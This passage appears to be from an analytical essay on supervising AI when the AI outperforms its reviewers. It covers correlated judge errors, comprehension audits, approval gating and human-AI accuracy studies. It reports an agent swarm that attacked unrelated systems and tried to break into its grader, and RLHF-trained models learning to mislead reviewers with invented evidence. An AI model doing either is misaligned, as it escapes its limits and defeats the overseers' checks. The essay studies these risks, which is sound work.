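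If the guard has no lead over an equally capable opponent, extra steps only lower the chance of success. When the guard trails by 400 points both at the game and in general ability, one step succeeds 9.1 percent of the time and two steps succeed 5.8 percent of the time. A chain can therefore extend an advantage that supervisors already have but can't create one. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, although a model that a guard wrongly approved would become the next guard.

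### Models that make the same mistakes

An AI checker is most useful when it notices what the worker missed, and it can't do that if both have the same blind spot. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and r is the correlation between their errors, both accept a share

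p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two checkers each accept 20 percent of false claims. If their errors are unrelated, 4 percent of false claims will get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, 9.8 percent will.

Choosing a checker from a different developer is an obvious remedy that appears to help little. When Gorbett and colleagues read 15 models' judgments from their internal activity, the correlation was 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 across families. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families, at 8.9 percent compared with 9.8 percent within them. With another way of reading the models, it was slightly higher across families, at 8.9 percent compared with 8.4 percent. The formula shows why the choice of family matters so little, and why a more accurate checker can help more than a more different one.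 In the example above, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share to 8.2 percent, while keeping the correlation at 0.36 and cutting each model's error rate to 15 percent reduces it to 6.8 percent.

However, more accurate models may also be more alike. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the mistakes of more capable models overlapped more, even after allowing for accuracy. They also found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves. A large model from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67 percent of those from one of Meta's Llama models, even though the Llama model scored 51 percent on a multiple-choice version of the questions and the smaller Qwen model scored 41 percent.

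*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that model judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked shared mistakes as correct. They underrated models more accurate than themselves, presumably because they marked right answers as wrong when their own answers differed. This matters more for a reversed gap, because a weak judge without other help may penalise a strong model for being right.

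A larger panel of judges doesn't help much. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one contradicted the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. By a standard formula from survey statistics, nine such judges provide as much information as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would provide less than 2.6 judges' worth. The majority was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single judge. If the judges had erred independently, the majority would be expected to be right about 94 percent of the time. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9 percent of the time. Kohli scored the answers against the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of these "errors" are debatable. But *Decision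 Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found correlated errors between two kinds of AI judge on a different task, and using the vendors' more expensive models didn't remove them.

### Knowing what to compare

A checker can also have all the knowledge it needs and not use it. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) asked nine language models to read a customer's exchange with an assistant and decide whether the assistant had revealed somebody else's details. In some cases the detail was obviously of the wrong kind, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. A 20-line program that checked whether each detail was of the right kind caught all of these cases. The models averaged 61 percent, where guessing would score 50 percent, and Xu could not detect any advantage for the more capable ones. When Xu told the models to make the same check, their average rose from 59 to 84 percent.

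Any of these models could presumably distinguish a blood type from an address, but somebody has to think to make the comparison, as with the conflicting readings at Texas City. In Xu's experiment a person supplied that idea, so the machine's ability helped only once a supervisor knew what to ask for.

In other cases the wrong detail was as plausible as the right one, so no monitor could have spotted it from the conversation alone. The monitor needed the result of running the same request again with the other customer's data changed, and a rule for comparing the two results. Given both, the models averaged 90 percent. When Xu told them to imagine the second run instead, they did no better than chance.

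Automated reviewers also need to be checked. Xu had two leading AI models review an earlier version of the test, and they approved all 40 of its scenarios. A simple statistical test then found that the other customer's detail was the larger or later value in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, so a monitor could have scored well by using this pattern. Three of Xu's findings disappeared once the test was corrected. Another model assigned to review the reviewers would have needed checking too.

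The series of checkers has to end with something people can trust without relying on another checker, such as the small program that checks proofs in Lean or Xu's statistical test. Where no such mechanical check exists, people can measure an AI judge's error rate on a sample of work with known answers, as *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* recommends. That requires somebody who can find the answers, and a judge that does well on easy cases may do worse on cases that nobody can mark. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) combine the concerns of many weak overseers and make a system more cautious after each bad outcome, which provably limits how often bad outcomes happen. But their method needs a safe action to fall back on and someone who can recognise a bad outcome afterwards, so it would be little help with the dam's spillway.

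### Use at AI laboratories

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield wrote in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) that no leading laboratory had been documented using scalable oversight protocols in production. Laboratories may be using them without saying so, since they don't publish everything about how they train and check their models.

AI companies do use AI to check AI in less formal ways. Bodkin and colleagues quote a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher who said that staff had "really no choice" but to ask another copy of the company's Astra model to read the first one's output. They also cite an account by Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, that Anthropic had reached a stage of automation in which automatic reviews check the work and people step in only for exceptions. This resembles Garicano's hierarchy, except that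 a machine decides which problems a person sees. If the reviewing model has the same blind spot as the model that did the work, no person sees the problem.

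## The case for limiting automated systems to what people can follow

When staff see only the exceptions that a reviewing model sends them, their company can slow the work down until they can follow all of it. Supporters of this approach accept that a reversed skill gap is dangerous. They think supervision needs a person who understands the work, and that no arrangement of machines has yet removed that need. In their view, operators should restrict a system's pace, scope or methods until somebody can follow it, and developers should not build the system if no restriction would be enough.

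### Four kinds of limit

The mildest limit is a boundary that engineers set in advance and the system enforces by itself. Manheim and Homewood mention automatic flight guidance, which pilots may use only at specified altitudes and speeds and in specified weather, and medical infusion pumps, which have set dose and flow ranges. A nurse doesn't have to watch an infusion constantly if the pump cannot exceed a safe dose. But fixed limits can replace a human supervisor only if engineers can formally describe every situation where the limits must hold. Engineers do this routinely for pumps, but they can't do it for a system whose surroundings keep changing or whose range of actions is open-ended.

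A stricter rule requires the system to get a person's approval before it does anything irreversible. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) call this action gating in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They would also specify what an AI agent may do without approval, so that people can focus on decisions that need judgement. An agent that tidies a company's files might move them freely but need permission to delete one.

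People who get many approval requests tend to stop reading them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also warn that if developers treat quick approvals as a sign of success and train on them, later versions may learn to produce confident plans that are easy to skim. An approval rate of 99 percent could mean the agent is excellent or the approver has stopped looking. One of their remedies is to plant known errors in the agent's output and see whether the approver catches them.

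An even stricter rule is to let AI advise but never act. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) would reserve this rule for high-risk work such as surgery and the use of weapons. They would let AI handle data entry alone and propose content moderation decisions under human supervision. They also say that a doctor who disputes an AI diagnosis must be able to change it, and that the change must take effect. This protects the patient only if the doctor can tell when the diagnosis is wrong.

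The last kind of limit forbids developers from building certain systems. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues for a ban on agents that can write and run their own code beyond constraints set in advance. This is looser in one respect than an adviser-only rule, because it would still allow agents that carry out long tasks with tools people have given them.

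### The argument against fully autonomous agents

The 2025 paper ranks systems by how much the AI model controls. At the lowest level, the model produces text that doesn't affect what the program does next. At the second, it chooses between paths that developers have written; at the third, it chooses which tools to use and how; and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the top level, it writes new code and runs it. Below the top level, developers decide which functions exist, so they can prevent an agent from contacting outsiders by leaving out any function that would let it, but an agent that writes its own code can write that function itself.

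Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues examined how 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety, are affected as systems become more autonomous. They concluded that the risks to people grow with each level of autonomy and that full autonomy has no clear benefit to offset them. They also describe a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles approaching. Bomber crews went to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error.

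The false alarm is a good argument for requiring human approval before a missile launch, but it is weak evidence about software agents. Catching it also depended on people having time to check and a second source to check against. The survey of values doesn't estimate how much risk each level of autonomy adds. "No clear benefit" seems too strong, because the same survey lists efficiency and assistance among the things that can improve with autonomy. A more defensible claim is that the last step up in autonomy adds too little to justify losing the ability to rule an action out.

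A ban would also need to define clearly what it prohibits. An agent that writes and runs code on an isolated computer stays within constraints set in advance, so the ban as worded would allow it. But the paper's ranking puts any model that writes and runs new code at the top level, which would include a great many agents already in use. Bodkin and colleagues write that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75 percent of their new code.

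If the ban is applied as worded, its effect depends on whether the constraints on a system hold. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face in which a swarm of agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, but he says that similar, less severe incidents have happened at his own company. These cases support the worry behind the ban, but they also suggest that a developer could break it by accident.

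### Examining the people who build AI

A rule that people must understand the work needs a way to check whether they do. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits for companies that use AI to do AI research. Independent auditors choose a "contribution", such as a change to how a model is trained, or a finished experiment and its conclusions. It may be the work of hundreds of AI agents. The auditors then question the staff who directed the work and accepted its results, in a meeting like a thesis defence that lasts perhaps ninety minutes. The staff get too little notice to cram. They may use AI to find and display material but not to answer questions.

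The staff need to thoroughly understand the design, how the software behaves and the process they followed, and to be familiar with the findings and the analysis. A team may divide this knowledge, as long as at least one person can answer for each important aspect. The auditors look for understanding that the team already had when it approved the work.

The grade is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A conditional pass sets a deadline for closing gaps in less critical areas, while a single critical gap results in a failure. After a failure, the team stops developing the contribution, and the company pauses all releases that depend on it, including internal ones, until auditors verify that the staff have closed the gap. These restrictions stay in place during an appeal. If a unit fails repeatedly, it loses its authority to release anything, and the company must withdraw the affected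 releases. The company may not discipline individuals for failing, which partly addresses Elish's concern about overseers who take the blame.

The audits limit the research to what people can follow, but not the AI it produces. Teams don't have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does beyond what the field understands. No team could pass without this exemption, but it leaves out much of what worries people about AI. A team could pass every audit and still not know why its model sometimes gives dishonest answers.

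Results that people can check without understanding them, such as OpenAI's mostly incomprehensible proof about fluid flow, pose a different difficulty. A strict requirement that people understand a result would forbid anyone to rely on that proof. Bodkin and colleagues are more flexible, rejecting AI review as a substitute for human understanding only as long as nobody has proved the review adequate.

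### How many audits are enough

Auditors can examine only a sample. Suppose the staff would fail on a share f of all contributions. One audit chosen at random then has a chance of 1 − f of finding nothing wrong, and n independent audits all find nothing with a chance of (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them finds a failure is therefore

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits give a chance of 1 − 0.75¹⁷, or 99.2 percent, of finding at least one failure, while 16 fall just short of 99 percent. If one in 20 would fail, reaching 99 percent takes 90 audits. Bodkin and colleagues also give 17 and 90 for these two cases. At a failure rate of 1 percent it would take 459 audits, so at low rates they would have auditors look for warning signs, such as unusually little human review, as well as choosing contributions at random.

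The formula assumes that auditors recognise every failure they meet. If they recognise only half, a failure rate of 25 percent looks to them like 12.5 percent, and they need 35 audits instead of 17.

Audits that find one failure can still miss most of the others. Suppose a laboratory makes 1,000 contributions in a quarter and its staff do not properly understand 250 of them. Seventeen random audits would catch about four of these, and the other 246 would go ahead. Random audits are good at detecting a decline in understanding across a whole laboratory, which is their main purpose, but they are unlikely to stop any particular piece of work that nobody understands. To prevent such work, the scheme has to rely on staff keeping up because they might be audited next, like a contractor who faces random inspections.

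Nobody had tried the scheme when Bodkin and colleagues proposed it in October 2026. They suggest a pilot of 22 audits, which would have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one failure if one contribution in ten would fail. The pilot would take two auditors about three months, or some 1,000 hours in total, and the laboratory's staff about 150 hours, not counting the work of bringing the auditors in and giving them access. That is a small expense for a large AI company, but failures in the pilot would not stop any work, so it would not measure the cost of a halted release, which is probably larger. Bodkin and colleagues also concede that if everyone passed, they could not tell from the pilot whether the staff were good or the audits too weak.

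### What it costs to let AI only advise

Ide and Talamàs use their version of Garicano's hierarchy to compare an AI that is allowed to work alone with one that is only allowed to answer questions. Suppose the AI can solve 85 percent of problems and spends half a period on each question. Computing power is plentiful enough that there are more AI systems than people for them to work with.

If AI may work alone, a period of its time is worth 0.85 solved problems, because that is what it would produce by itself. A worker who can solve nothing unaided takes every problem to the AI and ends up with 0.85 solved. The advice uses half a period of AI time, which costs 0.425, so the worker earns the remaining 0.425. If AI may only advise, spare systems have no other use, so the price of their time falls to zero and the worker earns the full 0.85.

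The rule has the opposite effect on experts. Where AI may work alone, someone who can solve 97 percent of problems can supervise about 13 AI workers, each of which gets stuck 15 percent of the time. After paying for the AI, the expert earns 1.6, compared with 0.97 for working alone. An adviser-only rule takes those AI workers away. In the model, this lowers total output because much of the computing power goes unused. It also lowers the earnings of the most knowledgeable people and of computer owners, while the least knowledgeable people gain. Ide and Talamàs present the choice as a trade-off between output and equality, and leave measuring the size of both effects to later research.

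The model does not account for safety. In it, an AI that fails to solve a problem produces nothing, but it does no damage, and everyone can see how much everyone else knows. Limiting what AI may do can therefore only reduce output.

Suppose instead that one in ten of the AI's failures goes unnoticed and does damage equal to the value of D solved problems. An AI working alone then produces 0.85 − 0.015 × D on average, which is negative once D exceeds about 57. A wrong answer to a customer's question seldom does 57 times as much harm as a right answer does good, but a spillway of the wrong size could do far more harm than that. On these numbers, limits that depend on the risk, like those of Liu and Xu, look better than a single rule for all work. Even then, an adviser-only rule prevents the damage only if the person notices the bad advice. The worker who gained most from the rule in the example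 above could solve nothing unaided, so they might be the least likely to notice.

### Competitors who do not slow down

A firm that limits its automated systems to what its staff can follow works more slowly, while much of the benefit of fewer accidents goes to other people. If its competitors don't slow down too, it may lose customers to them without making anyone safer.

In his essay, Amodei wants AI developers to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up, but one company can do only part of this alone. Anthropic committed to one of his three steps, giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Common limits on pace would require companies in democratic countries to agree, with help from governments because some kinds of coordination are legally difficult. An attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments would follow. In a sequel, *We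 Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for legal "speed limits" on the use of AI to improve AI. He still thinks a complete pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter post that draws on a Reuters report, states that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve the next one, whereas Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The difference probably gives a fair idea of how much caution a company will impose on itself while its competitors are free to hurry. A waiting period is a cruder limit than an audit, because two weeks can pass without anyone understanding the model any better.

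Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests that a laboratory should work out how fast it can advance safely and promise not to go faster, unless keeping the promise would make it fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. This exception would let careful laboratories stay competitive, but the promise would lapse just when competition is fiercest. Two laboratories could each consider the other reckless and claim the exception, so someone independent would have to decide which was right.

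Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the AI industry should regulate itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when its chief executive proposed a slowdown. A leader may well gain more from a general slowdown than a company trying to catch up, which is a reason to be wary of letting Anthropic choose the terms. But a law could still be worth having, and it would bind Anthropic too. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, responded favourably to the proposal. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that AI legislation in the United States has largely stalled, though that could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027.

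Competition is a much stronger objection to voluntary limits than to legal ones. Airlines compete hard, but none can win customers by using automatic flight guidance outside its permitted conditions, because the rule applies to all of them. The objection remains serious for AI developers in different countries, because they have no common regulator.

### Systems that have to be faster than people

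A nuclear reactor's protection system monitors readings such as power and pressure. If one of them crosses a set limit, the system shuts the reactor down within seconds by dropping control rods into the core. If an operator had to approve every shutdown, the approval would sometimes come too late to prevent an accident. Human intervention doesn't always help even when there is time for it, as the accident at Three Mile Island showed.

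Someone who wants to limit machines to what people can follow can reply that people do follow a reactor's protection system, just not while it is acting. Engineers can spend months studying a rule that shuts the reactor down at a certain pressure and testing it against every accident they can think of. This works because the rule is simple and because shutting down is usually the safe thing to do, even though the fuel still needs cooling afterwards. The drawback is that a system this simple can respond to an accident only in ways its designers planned.

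Tasks that need both speed and invention pose a much harder problem for this position. Amodei expects AI to be among the best defences against other AI that is carelessly built or maliciously used. A program that protects a hospital's network from automated attacks might have seconds to respond to a method nobody has seen before. Engineers can't write a fixed rule for that, and no person could approve each step in time. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues would ban such a program if it were allowed to write and run any code, but the attackers would ignore the ban.

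A compromise would be to let the program take reversible steps immediately but require permission for permanent ones. For example, it could disconnect a computer from the network on its own but would have to ask before erasing the computer's disk. Reconnecting a computer takes a minute, which may be too long if a patient's ventilator depends on it, so someone who knows the hospital would have to decide in advance which machines the program may never disconnect.

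## Whether a less skilled reviewer improves results

A rule that someone must approve a program's irreversible actions protects the hospital only if that person's decisions are better than the program's. Reviewers correct mistakes, but they also change answers that were right, and a less skilled reviewer may add more errors than they remove.

### How accurate a reviewer has to be

Suppose a share a of a worker's outputs is right. The reviewer corrects a share d of the wrong ones and spoils a share f of the right ones. Review then raises the share of right outputs only if

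(1 − a) × d > a × f.

If a worker produces 1,000 outputs, 900 of them correct, and a reviewer fixes half of the errors, she fixes 50. She therefore improves the results only if she spoils fewer than 50 of the 900 correct outputs, or 5.6 percent. If the worker improves until 990 outputs are correct, the reviewer fixes only five and must spoil fewer than five of the 990, or 0.51 percent. With no change in her own accuracy, a reviewer who spoils 2 percent of correct outputs would produce a net gain of 32 correct outputs in the first case and a net loss of about 15 in the second.

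Rearranging the inequality gives d/f > a/(1 − a). To improve work that is 90 percent right, a reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong output as a right one. At 99 percent, she must be more than 99 times as likely. The mediocre auditor who caught 80 percent of careless jobs and condemned 20 percent of careful ones has a ratio of only four. Large fines could still make him useful as a deterrent. But if he redid the work with the same accuracy, he would improve it only when less than 80 percent of it was already right.

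The inequality does not include skill at the task. Lean's kernel rejects faulty proofs and hardly ever rejects a sound one, so it is an excellent reviewer of proofs it could never produce. But it cannot repair the proofs it rejects, so someone else has to. Rejecting the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question leaves the right one, but an engineer who finds an error in a dam's spillway calculation still doesn't know how big the spillway should be.

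### People alone, AI alone and both together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools the largest body of evidence on what a human reviewer adds. It covers 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 percent of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

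On average, people and AI working together did worse than whichever of them did better alone. The gap was 0.23 (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) in Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. But the result depended heavily on who was better at the task. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better, and fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

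The AI did help the people it outperformed, who scored 0.74 higher with it than without it. A hospital that must have a doctor make the diagnosis would therefore benefit from giving the doctor such a system, but if the system could diagnose alone, adding the doctor would reduce accuracy.

One experiment in the collection used the same design for several tasks. The AI was right 73 percent of the time on each of the two tasks below.

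| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People must have corrected at least 63 percent of the AI's errors on the birds to raise accuracy from 73 to 90 percent. On the hotel reviews, where accuracy fell from 73 to 69 percent, they must have changed at least 5 percent of its right answers to wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, which fits these numbers. If people and the AI made their errors on the hotel reviews independently, someone who always knew which of them to believe would have scored about 88 percent. The less skilled people could therefore have improved on the AI's results, but they could not tell when to overrule it.

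The averages call for caution because results varied enormously between experiments, and many participants were students or people doing small paid tasks online. Using the better of two measured scores as the standard also makes it slightly too hard to meet, because this favours whichever party was lucky. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports no overall effect in either direction in the studies from 2022 and 2023, which gives some reason to think that the loss was shrinking.

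The kind of task matters most for the dispute about checking and doing. About 85 percent of the results came from tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, and in most of these both the person and the AI made the complete decision. In the hotel review task, for example, the person judged the review again from the beginning, with the AI's opinion as a hint, rather than following a proof or running a test. In the few experiments where people created something, such as a text, the combination did better than either the person or the AI alone by 0.19, though this difference could be due to chance.

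Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, updated the work for generative AI, which writes text or makes images. AI agents found the studies and extracted the numbers, collecting 1,955 results from 420 papers by October 2026. In these, people did better with AI than without it by 0.53. Only 54 of the 451 experiments also measured the AI alone. In those, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 after removing outliers. The loss therefore did not disappear with newer systems. Results tended to be better in experiments that divided the work between people and AI, though other differences between the experiments might explain that. The agents may also have made mistakes that went unnoticed, because people checked only 30 papers at each stage.

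*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a small 2024 trial that shows how large the loss can be. Fifty doctors diagnosed written cases, some with access to a language model. Those with access had a median score of 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

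### Radiologists who count the same evidence twice

A reviewer who knows less than the machine can avoid making results worse by always deferring to it. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) examines why reviewers who use their own judgement gain so little. In the study, 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's predictions and sometimes with the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. The study measured accuracy as agreement with five experienced specialists, because most of the conditions in question have no definitive test. The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, but seeing the history did.

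The radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's predictions, which helped when the AI was confident and hurt when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own judgment, and treated them as independent evidence even though both were based on the same image. Giving the predictions too little weight would only have reduced their benefit, but treating them as independent can make a radiologist's assessment worse than if she had never seen them.

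Suppose one patient in ten has a condition, and a shadow on the X-ray is four times as likely in patients who have it. The shadow raises the odds from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 31 percent. The AI also reports signs of the condition, based only on the same shadow. If the radiologist counts this as new evidence of equal strength, the odds become 16:9, or 64 percent, and she makes a diagnosis that the evidence doesn't support.

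*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a formula for this mistake. Let τ₀ be the information available before anyone looks at the case, τ_H the information in the person's evidence and τ_A the information in the AI's, with T as the sum of all three. Let λ measure how far the two sets of evidence overlap, with zero for none. The expected error of a person who ignores the overlap is

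1/T + 2λτ_A/T²,

compared with 1/(τ₀ + τ_A) for the AI alone. The second term is the penalty for overlap, and it grows with λ.

Suppose τ₀ = 1 and τ_A = 4. A reviewer whose evidence is as informative as the AI's (τ_H = 4) improves on the AI unless λ is above 0.9. A reviewer with a quarter as much information (τ_H = 1) makes the result worse once λ passes 0.15. The weaker reviewer adds less, so less double counting is enough to cancel the benefit. This is a more precise reason to worry about a reversed skill gap than the general idea that unskilled people make mistakes, and it suggests that the reviewer should know something the machine does not.

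Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, most cases should go either to a radiologist or to the AI, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. Alex Moehring adds in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* that a slightly weaker AI could work better with people if it learned from information they don't already have.

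Radiologists may become more willing to follow AI over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, tracked 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs at one American hospital system. Radiologists rejected 30 percent of the clots the AI flagged in its first year of use, and 12 percent by the second. They might have learned that the AI was usually right, or they might have stopped checking properly, and records of agreement can't distinguish between the two. Some radiologists still rejected half of the AI's findings after years of use, while others accepted nearly all.

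It is also unclear how much a reviewer's experience matters, and experience is a poor measure of skill. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) found that years of experience did not reliably predict which of 140 radiologists would gain from AI. However, *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* reports that junior clinicians with AI were less accurate than senior clinicians with AI, after adjusting for the type of scan. These findings are compatible because two people can gain equally from AI and still differ in accuracy.

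### Judges who override a risk score

Bail judges decide whether to release defendants before trial, and in many American courts an algorithm first estimates the risk that a defendant will miss a hearing or commit a crime. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines what happened when judges in one large city overruled the algorithm. The study period was October 2016 to March 2020, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

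Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. But because judges received cases more or less at random, the researchers could estimate this from similar defendants whom more lenient judges had released. They also compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that a preference for releasing more people would not look like a lack of skill.

Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Nearly 70 percent would have done better by choosing at random which recommendations to override. The judges' discretion raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. These judges were experienced professionals doing their normal work, so the laboratory results probably aren't just due to unmotivated student participants.

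The other 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm. They had no more years of experience than their colleagues and used the information in the algorithm's files in much the same way. They seem to have done better because of information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they gave more importance to mental health, drug use and money. The weaker judges relied more on factors such as race, and became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

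Chouldechova (2022) studied a child abuse hotline where a software fault caused a risk-scoring tool to show some workers the wrong scores. Workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when its score was wrong. They could notice that a score didn't fit a particular case without being better than the tool at predicting abuse across thousands of families.

Authority and incentives may also affect how judges respond to recommendations. Albright compared bail cases with and without an algorithm's recommendation and found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. She thinks judges may be more willing to release someone when they can share the blame for a mistake. If so, some judges agree with the algorithm to protect themselves, and their agreement is not evidence that they checked its work.

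### A screening trial without an AI-only group

Breast cancer screening has been studied in much larger trials, with real patients and outcomes that doctors can confirm. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial of 105,934 women. Two radiologists read every mammogram in the control group. In the other group, an AI system sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, and marked suspicious areas for them (ecancer, *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, 2026).

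Screening with AI found 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and 98.5 percent of healthy women in both groups were correctly cleared. Cancers found between screenings were slightly less common in the AI group, at 1.55 per 1,000 women versus 1.76, though chance could explain that difference. An earlier analysis of the trial found that AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 percent.

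This is strong evidence that AI can improve a screening service run by radiologists, but not that radiologists improve the AI's results, because the trial had no group in which the AI read the images alone. Jessie Gommers, the first author, correctly told ecancer that the trial does not support replacing radiologists, since at least one of them still read every image. For the same reason, the trial can't show that replacing them would do harm.

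*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study of 463,094 women, leaves the same question open. It reported that radiologists found 17.6 percent more cancers per woman screened when they used AI. But the comparison was again with two radiologists, and the radiologists also chose when to use the system.

A smaller Swedish study by Dembrower and colleagues did include AI alone. According to *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, it covered 58,344 women. Two radiologists found 250 cancers, AI alone found 246, and one radiologist plus AI found 261. With a radiologist added, the AI's total rose by 15 cancers, or about 6 percent. That looks like a useful contribution from a reviewer roughly equal to the AI. However, a second reader of any kind will find some extra cancers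 if either reader can flag a case, and the screening service also has to consider how many healthy women it calls back.

### When the worker learns to please the reviewer

So far the reviewer's ability to spot errors has been treated as fixed, but it may fall if the worker learns from the reviewer's decisions. Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to produce answers that the second one rates highly. If people sometimes approve wrong answers, the first model may learn to give wrong answers of that kind.

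Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Thirty-five people answered questions about long texts in three minutes, and ten students checked programs in ten minutes. For the texts, the researchers tried one reward model trained on general preferences and another trained for the task. In all three settings, people approved more of the language model's answers after training, but the share of right answers barely changed.

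| Setting | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Texts, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After the model was trained, reviewers caught about 52 percent of the errors in its programs, down from about 70 percent, although they spent slightly longer on each program and wrote slightly more tests. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test a reviewer wrote. For the texts, the model had become better at inventing quotations and statistics.

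In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious problems with the set-up. During training, the software cut the texts so short that 86 to 88 percent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never received the text. The model could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and it learned to sound convincing instead. When they fixed these faults and used a newer model in the general-reward setting, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. They did not repeat the tests with human reviewers. They examined the programming task less closely and doubted that similar faults explained most of the effect there.

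In a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original team defended its claim, arguing that many companies cut long inputs and that real reviewers with little time don't read long documents either. The critics have the better case on whether ordinary training has this effect, because a developer would normally try to give a model the text it is answering questions about. But the human results still matter for supervision because they show that a model can become much better at getting past reviewers when its training signal comes from a judge who can't tell whether an answer is right. A reviewer across a large skill gap may be in that position even when the software works correctly.

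*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern. After RLHF, more than 80 percent of a model's answers got the highest satisfaction rating, but the answers also contained more empty rhetoric, vague wording and unverified claims. This can also happen when the judge is an AI, as with the Gemini model that learned what convinced a weaker Gemini model.

### Reviewers who are there for the rare disaster

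The main reply to this evidence is that average accuracy is the wrong measure. A hospital may keep a doctor in charge to stop the one prescription in a thousand that would kill somebody, even if the doctor makes some other decisions worse. Vaccaro and colleagues themselves wrote in 2024 that it could be worth including a person for this reason even if the AI is more accurate on average.

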